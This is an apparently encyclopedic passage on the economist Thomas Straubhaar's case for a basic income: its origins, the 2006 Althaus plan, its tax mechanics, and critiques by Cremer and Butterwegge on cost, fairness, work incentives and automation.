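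Straubhaar extended his optimism to the whole economy in *Die Stunde der Optimisten* ("The hour of the optimists", 2019), a book about how the economy of the future will work. The pandemic began within months, and German output in 2025 was barely higher than in 2019. A few weak years cannot refute a view about long-run progress, but they do show that Germany adapted less easily than an optimist might have hoped.

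### Writing for Die Welt

Straubhaar has also been a columnist for *Die Welt*, a conservative daily. In May 2016 he argued there for a basic income, under a headline that used Erhard's phrase "prosperity for all". The phrase suited the paper's readers because it presented an idea that many of them associated with the left as a continuation of the social market economy.

In 2004, Speth listed the newspaper among INSM's media partners, together with *Handelsblatt*, *Wirtschaftswoche* and others. That was twelve years before the basic income column, and it is not evidence that INSM influenced what Straubhaar wrote there.

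## How a market liberal came to advocate a basic income

Straubhaar regards a basic income as part of the same programme as his earlier call for low earners to accept less pay, though the two may seem at odds. He argues that if the state guarantees everyone enough to live on, it no longer needs minimum wages or other labour market rules to protect people from poverty.

### His own account of the beginnings

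In *Grundeinkommen JETZT!*, Straubhaar (2021) traced the idea to his years in Bern. On his first day as a research assistant in October 1980, he had to proofread a four-volume work by Alfred Müller-Armack, the economist behind the concept of the social market economy. He concluded from it that a society should create wealth and distribute it by separate means, although both serve the same end.

He had already learned from a lecture on the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen that each policy goal needs its own instrument. In his view, a minimum wage breaks this rule because it uses the price of labour to fight poverty. A basic income would put all of social policy into one payment and leave markets to produce as much as possible.

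His third reason came from standing in for the professor in Freiburg in the early 1990s, when taxes and social contributions left him with a fraction of what he had earned in Bern or Basel. He saw no sense in running a social insurance system alongside the tax system, especially one that obliges only employees to contribute, and only up to an income ceiling.

By his own account, Straubhaar drafted his first plan after moving to the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg, well before the public debate of 2005 to 2007. He called it a "minimum income" and offered it as a liberal alternative to a minimum wage. But he wrote this account decades later, in a book promoting the idea, and it may make his path look more direct than it was. The Hamburg Appeal of 2005 asked for wage top-ups for people in work, not for an unconditional payment.

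### The Althaus plan and the 2008 study

In the mid-2000s Dieter Althaus, the Christian Democratic premier of Thuringia, asked Straubhaar to help him promote a Solidarisches Bürgergeld ("solidary citizen's income"), and Straubhaar agreed at once. *Keine Gerechtigkeit für niemand* (Butterwegge 2018) describes the plan Althaus presented in summer 2006. Adults would receive €600 a month and children €300, plus a €200 credit for health and care insurance. Earnings would be taxed at 50%, so a person earning €1,600 would pay €800 and receive €800. For people earning more than that, the payment would halve and the tax rate would fall to 25%.

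Sources differ on Straubhaar's part in the plan. A review by Albert Jörimann in Basic Income News calls him "one of the originators". Straubhaar writes that Althaus was already well prepared when he approached him, and names Althaus as the politician who put the plan forward. Straubhaar's version is more convincing, since he had little reason to play down his role in a book on the subject. He was an early supporter who supplied economic arguments.

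He set out those arguments with Ingrid Hohenleitner in a 2008 HWWI book, *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen und Solidarisches Bürgergeld*. They and their colleagues concluded that Germany could afford a basic income and that it could create up to 1.17 million full-time jobs, particularly low-paid ones. Michael Opielka, who also contributed to the book, called the Althaus plan a kind of wage subsidy for everyone.

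The 2008 study proposed more than a new payment. In a passage that Butterwegge quotes, Hohenleitner and Straubhaar foresaw an end to protection against dismissal, minimum wages and industry-wide pay agreements. Each company would negotiate its own wages and severance rules. This was close to the reasoning of the Hamburg Appeal. The estimate of 1.17 million jobs is an upper limit, and with so many changes at once, it would be hard to tell how many of those jobs were due to the basic income.

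Straubhaar thought the study came too late. Germany was at the start of a long upswing, and politicians saw less need for fundamental reform.

### A new case: ageing, digitalisation and AI

He took up the subject again in the second half of the 2010s. In June 2016 Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income by 77% to 23%. Straubhaar concluded that advocates had to say who would pay, and whether the money would replace existing benefits or supplement them.

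In *Radikal gerecht*, Straubhaar (2017) still argued that a simpler system would reward work better, but his main reasons were now ageing and digitalisation. People live longer and spend more years in retirement, while robots and AI take over a growing share of production. He concluded that a welfare state funded by contributions from wages would run short of money, and that it should also tax the income that owners receive from their machines.

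Straubhaar's figure for the basic income also rose, from €600 in 2006 to €1,000 in 2017, according to Jörimann's review in Basic Income News. The actual increase was smaller, because the 2006 plan added €200 for health and care insurance, while in the 2017 calculations people had to pay for their own insurance out of the €1,000.

In 2021, Straubhaar drew a further argument for a basic income from the pandemic. People had lost their jobs and businesses in the lockdowns although they had done everything the market required of them. He wrote that this showed why help had to come without conditions. He also feared that people were losing faith in the market economy just as China was challenging it from outside. *Thomas Straubhaar fordert*, NZZ Libro's announcement of the book, describes him as a left-liberal economist. That description needs some qualification, since he still wanted to abolish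 minimum wages.

The idea has stayed in German politics since then but has not won a majority. In October 2025 Hamburg's voters rejected a publicly funded trial, with about 63% against. In 2026 the federal digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, began a new debate about a basic income.

### How the plan works

Straubhaar (2018), in *Was ist ein Grundeinkommen, und wie funktioniert es?*, gives the most detailed version of the plan. The state would pay every citizen the same amount each month from birth to death, at the level of the subsistence minimum. Parliament could set a lower amount for children and a higher one for people with disabilities. The payment would replace:

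- state pensions and unemployment insurance;
- social assistance;
- housing benefit and child benefit.

Social insurance contributions would end too. Sick pay and holiday pay would continue, because employers and employees agree on them by contract. For health care he leaves three options open: compulsory basic insurance with a higher basic income to cover it, state vouchers for such insurance, or a free public health service.

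A tax on all personal income would fund the basic income, and whoever paid out the income would deduct the tax first. Wages, interest, rents, royalties, dividends and other distributed profits would all be taxed at the same rate, with no tax-free allowances. Profits would not be taxed until a company distributed them. Most people would no longer need to file a tax return.

What a person has left follows from a short formula, where *t* is the tax rate:

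net income = (1 − *t*) × earnings + basic income

Straubhaar uses a basic income of €1,000 a month and a tax rate of 50% as an illustration:

| Monthly earnings | Tax | Basic income | Money left | Net tax as a share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 | none |
| €2,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 | 0% |
| €5,000 | €2,500 | €1,000 | €3,500 | 30% |
| €10,000 | €5,000 | €1,000 | €6,000 | 40% |

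A person earning €2,000 breaks even. Anyone earning less receives money on balance, and anyone earning more pays. A professor earning €10,000 also gets the €1,000, but it only reduces her tax bill.

This is why Straubhaar calls the plan a tax reform at its core. In the example, people who earn more than €2,000 pay half of the excess in tax, and people who earn less receive half of the shortfall from the state. Milton Friedman proposed the same mechanism in 1962 as a negative income tax. Straubhaar concedes that Friedman probably meant it only to top up the income of working people who could not earn enough to live on. Straubhaar's plan also pays people who choose not to work.

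The plan would also lower the transfer withdrawal rate, the share of each extra euro that people lose through reduced benefits. In the existing system, someone who moves from benefits into work can lose 80 to 90 cents of each euro earned to reduced benefits, contributions and taxes, whereas everyone in the example would lose 50 cents.

### The waiting period for immigrants

Straubhaar suggests that immigrants should become entitled to the basic income in stages. For the first five or ten years, they could have the same social protection as in their country of origin. Over the next five or ten years, they would gradually acquire a right to the German payment. German citizens who moved abroad would keep the full payment. For immigrants who left again, he suggests making the full amount depend on, for example, thirty years of residence.

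He wants to prevent people from moving to Germany for the money. But the tax would apply from the first day, so unless the law made an exception, low-paid immigrants would help to finance a payment they could not yet claim. An immigrant earning €2,000 would pay €1,000 in tax and get nothing back, while a German colleague on the same wage would pay nothing on balance.

The rule could also conflict with European law. Straubhaar cited the concessions that the European Commission negotiated with Britain before the 2016 referendum as evidence that such a rule would be possible. Those concessions never took effect because Britain voted to leave. In Basic Income News, Jörimann objected on principle that linking the payment to nationality instead of residence seemed a relic of the nineteenth century.

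### Can it replace social insurance?

Straubhaar's rough calculation starts from a population of 80 million. Paying each person €12,000 a year would cost €960 billion. Germany's social budget, which covers public spending on everything from pensions to youth services, was €888 billion in 2015, or €72 billion less. That budget alone would pay for €925 a month per person, a figure Straubhaar gave in 2017, according to Basic Income News.

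The economist Georg Cremer, a former general secretary of the Catholic charity Caritas, objects to what this calculation leaves out. In 2018 Straubhaar made the case for a basic income and Cremer the case against it in *Das bedingungslose Grundeinkommen*. Cremer accepts that the sum works if Germany gives up its welfare state. But the social budget also pays for health insurance, nursing care, kindergartens and help for disabled people. Someone living on €1,000 would have to spend about €260 of it on health insurance. In Munich, where rents are high, a single person would then have about €190 a month less than on existing unemployment benefit.

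Pensions are another difficulty. The constitution protects the claims people have already earned, so the state would have to keep paying them for about fifty years alongside the basic income. Cremer notes that Straubhaar proposed in 2008 to cover these payments by borrowing, but did not explain the transition in his 2017 book.

Cremer calculates that if half of the social budget had to remain, the state would need another €444 billion a year. Taxes and contributions would rise by almost 15 percentage points, to about 55% of national output. Citing the economist Rigmar Osterkamp, he adds that most calculations result in an income tax of 40%, 50% or more, in some cases for a basic income well below €1,000. Straubhaar's 50% is within that range, but it would have to finance a relatively high payment.

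In *Grundeinkommen*, a lecture in Kiel, Straubhaar (2021) replied that affordability was the wrong question to start with, because a society should choose its goals first and then the means. He also argued that a basic income required no general tax increase, since the state would give back to people the money it took from them, though he acknowledged that some would gain and others lose.

Straubhaar is right that €960 billion exaggerates the burden, since most taxpayers would get part of their own money back. But this does not answer Cremer's point about services. If the state added health insurance for everyone at €260 a month, as two of Straubhaar's options imply, the cost would rise by about €250 billion a year. His tax base may also be too large. In a 2017 interview summarised by Basic Income News, he applied the 50% rate to all net value added, about €2.5 trillion, although his plan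 exempts the profits that companies retain.

The political scientist Christoph Butterwegge objects mainly that a basic income is unfair. He argues that justice requires the state to treat unequal cases unequally, whereas a basic income pays a billionaire and a woman with several jobs the same amount. He also expects the better-paid middle class to carry most of the cost. The tax rate for top earners would rise by only five percentage points, while people on middle incomes would pay 50% from the first euro.

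Straubhaar replies that net taxes matter, and that these rise with income, as in the table. Butterwegge answers that a tax system is progressive only if the rate on each additional euro also rises. Economists usually apply the weaker test, which the plan passes. Both men's comparisons for the middle class are incomplete. Butterwegge compares tax rates without the social contributions that employees would no longer pay. Straubhaar includes them, but they pay for pensions and unemployment insurance above the subsistence level, which people would have to replace privately. An employee who lost a well-paid job would immediately drop to €1,000.

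### Would people work less?

Pro-market opponents fear that a basic income would weaken people's will to work. Horst Siebert, a former president of the Kiel economics institute, called it an "absurd idea" that would ruin the work ethic and shrink production. Straubhaar replied that the welfare state already allows people to live at others' expense, and that few want to. He argued that a modern economy depends on people who are willing to achieve something and gains little from forcing others into badly paid work.

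Critics on the other side object that a basic income would be a paradise for employers, who could pay less because the state covered the rest. Straubhaar holds that employees would have more power than ever because they could turn down a bad job. That depends on the amount, and few people in an expensive city could refuse work for long with €740 left after health insurance.

Trials so far have found little sign that people stop working. In Finland, about 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. According to Straubhaar, they were healthier and more satisfied and did not become lazier, but they were no more likely to find work. He warns that little can be learned from the trial about an unconditional payment, since only the unemployed could take part. The results also give little support to the hope of 2008 that many more people would take jobs once they could keep more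 of their earnings.

In June 2021, a German pilot project began paying 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. The researchers reported in 2025 that recipients worked about 40 hours a week on average, the same as a comparison group. This is good evidence against the belief that people stop working once they have enough to live on. But the participants were 21 to 40 years old, lived alone and knew that the payments would end.

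The pilot also tested only part of Straubhaar's plan. Donors paid for it, so the recipients faced no 50% tax and kept their social insurance. In the debate with Straubhaar, Cremer worries that a higher tax will lead more people to work less or move into undeclared work, leaving less money for the basic income. Straubhaar accepts that a high basic income requires high tax rates and weakens the incentive to work. He thinks all social policy has this problem and that voters have to settle it when they choose the amount and the tax rate.

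### Will machines make paid work scarce?

In his 2017 interviews, according to Basic Income News, Straubhaar cited forecasts that digitalisation could eliminate almost half of all jobs in the long term. He expected digitalisation to affect train drivers, insurance brokers and accountants as well as supermarket cashiers. In *Radikal gerecht* he made the more cautious claim that humans would not run out of work, but that working hours would continue to shrink.

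He welcomes this. He writes that unemployment in the digital age will increasingly be a sign of technical success, because machines can take over work that is dirty, dangerous or dull. People could use the time to retrain or do something they find meaningful. In his view, the welfare state should help them before they get into difficulty, instead of pushing them into the next available job afterwards.

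Butterwegge considers the alarm about jobs unfounded. Mechanisation, electrification and computers all prompted similar predictions, and paid work did not run out. Even if work did run out, he sees no need for a basic income. The state could keep social insurance by making companies pay contributions on everything they produce instead of on wages alone. Enzo Weber, a labour market researcher at Germany's Institute for Employment Research, has likewise argued that digitalisation changes jobs more than it reduces their number.

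Employment in Germany rose from about 44 million people in 2017 to about 46 million in 2025, which supports the sceptics so far. But AI systems can now do far more office and programming work than they could in 2017, so these years are a poor guide to the next ten. In his Kiel lecture, Straubhaar similarly warned against extrapolating from the past and said that nobody knew what was right, an uncertainty that also applies to his own forecast.

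His expectation of less work is also hard to reconcile with his 2013 warning that an ageing Germany was short of skilled workers. Automation could fill such gaps without putting many people out of work. A basic income that encouraged people to work less would then come at a bad time.

The case for a broader tax base depends less on these forecasts. If a growing share of income goes to the owners of machines, wage contributions will raise less relative to total income, even if everyone who wants a job has one. Taxing capital income like wages would address this. But a government could do that while keeping pensions and unemployment insurance, so the argument supports Straubhaar's tax more strongly than his basic income.
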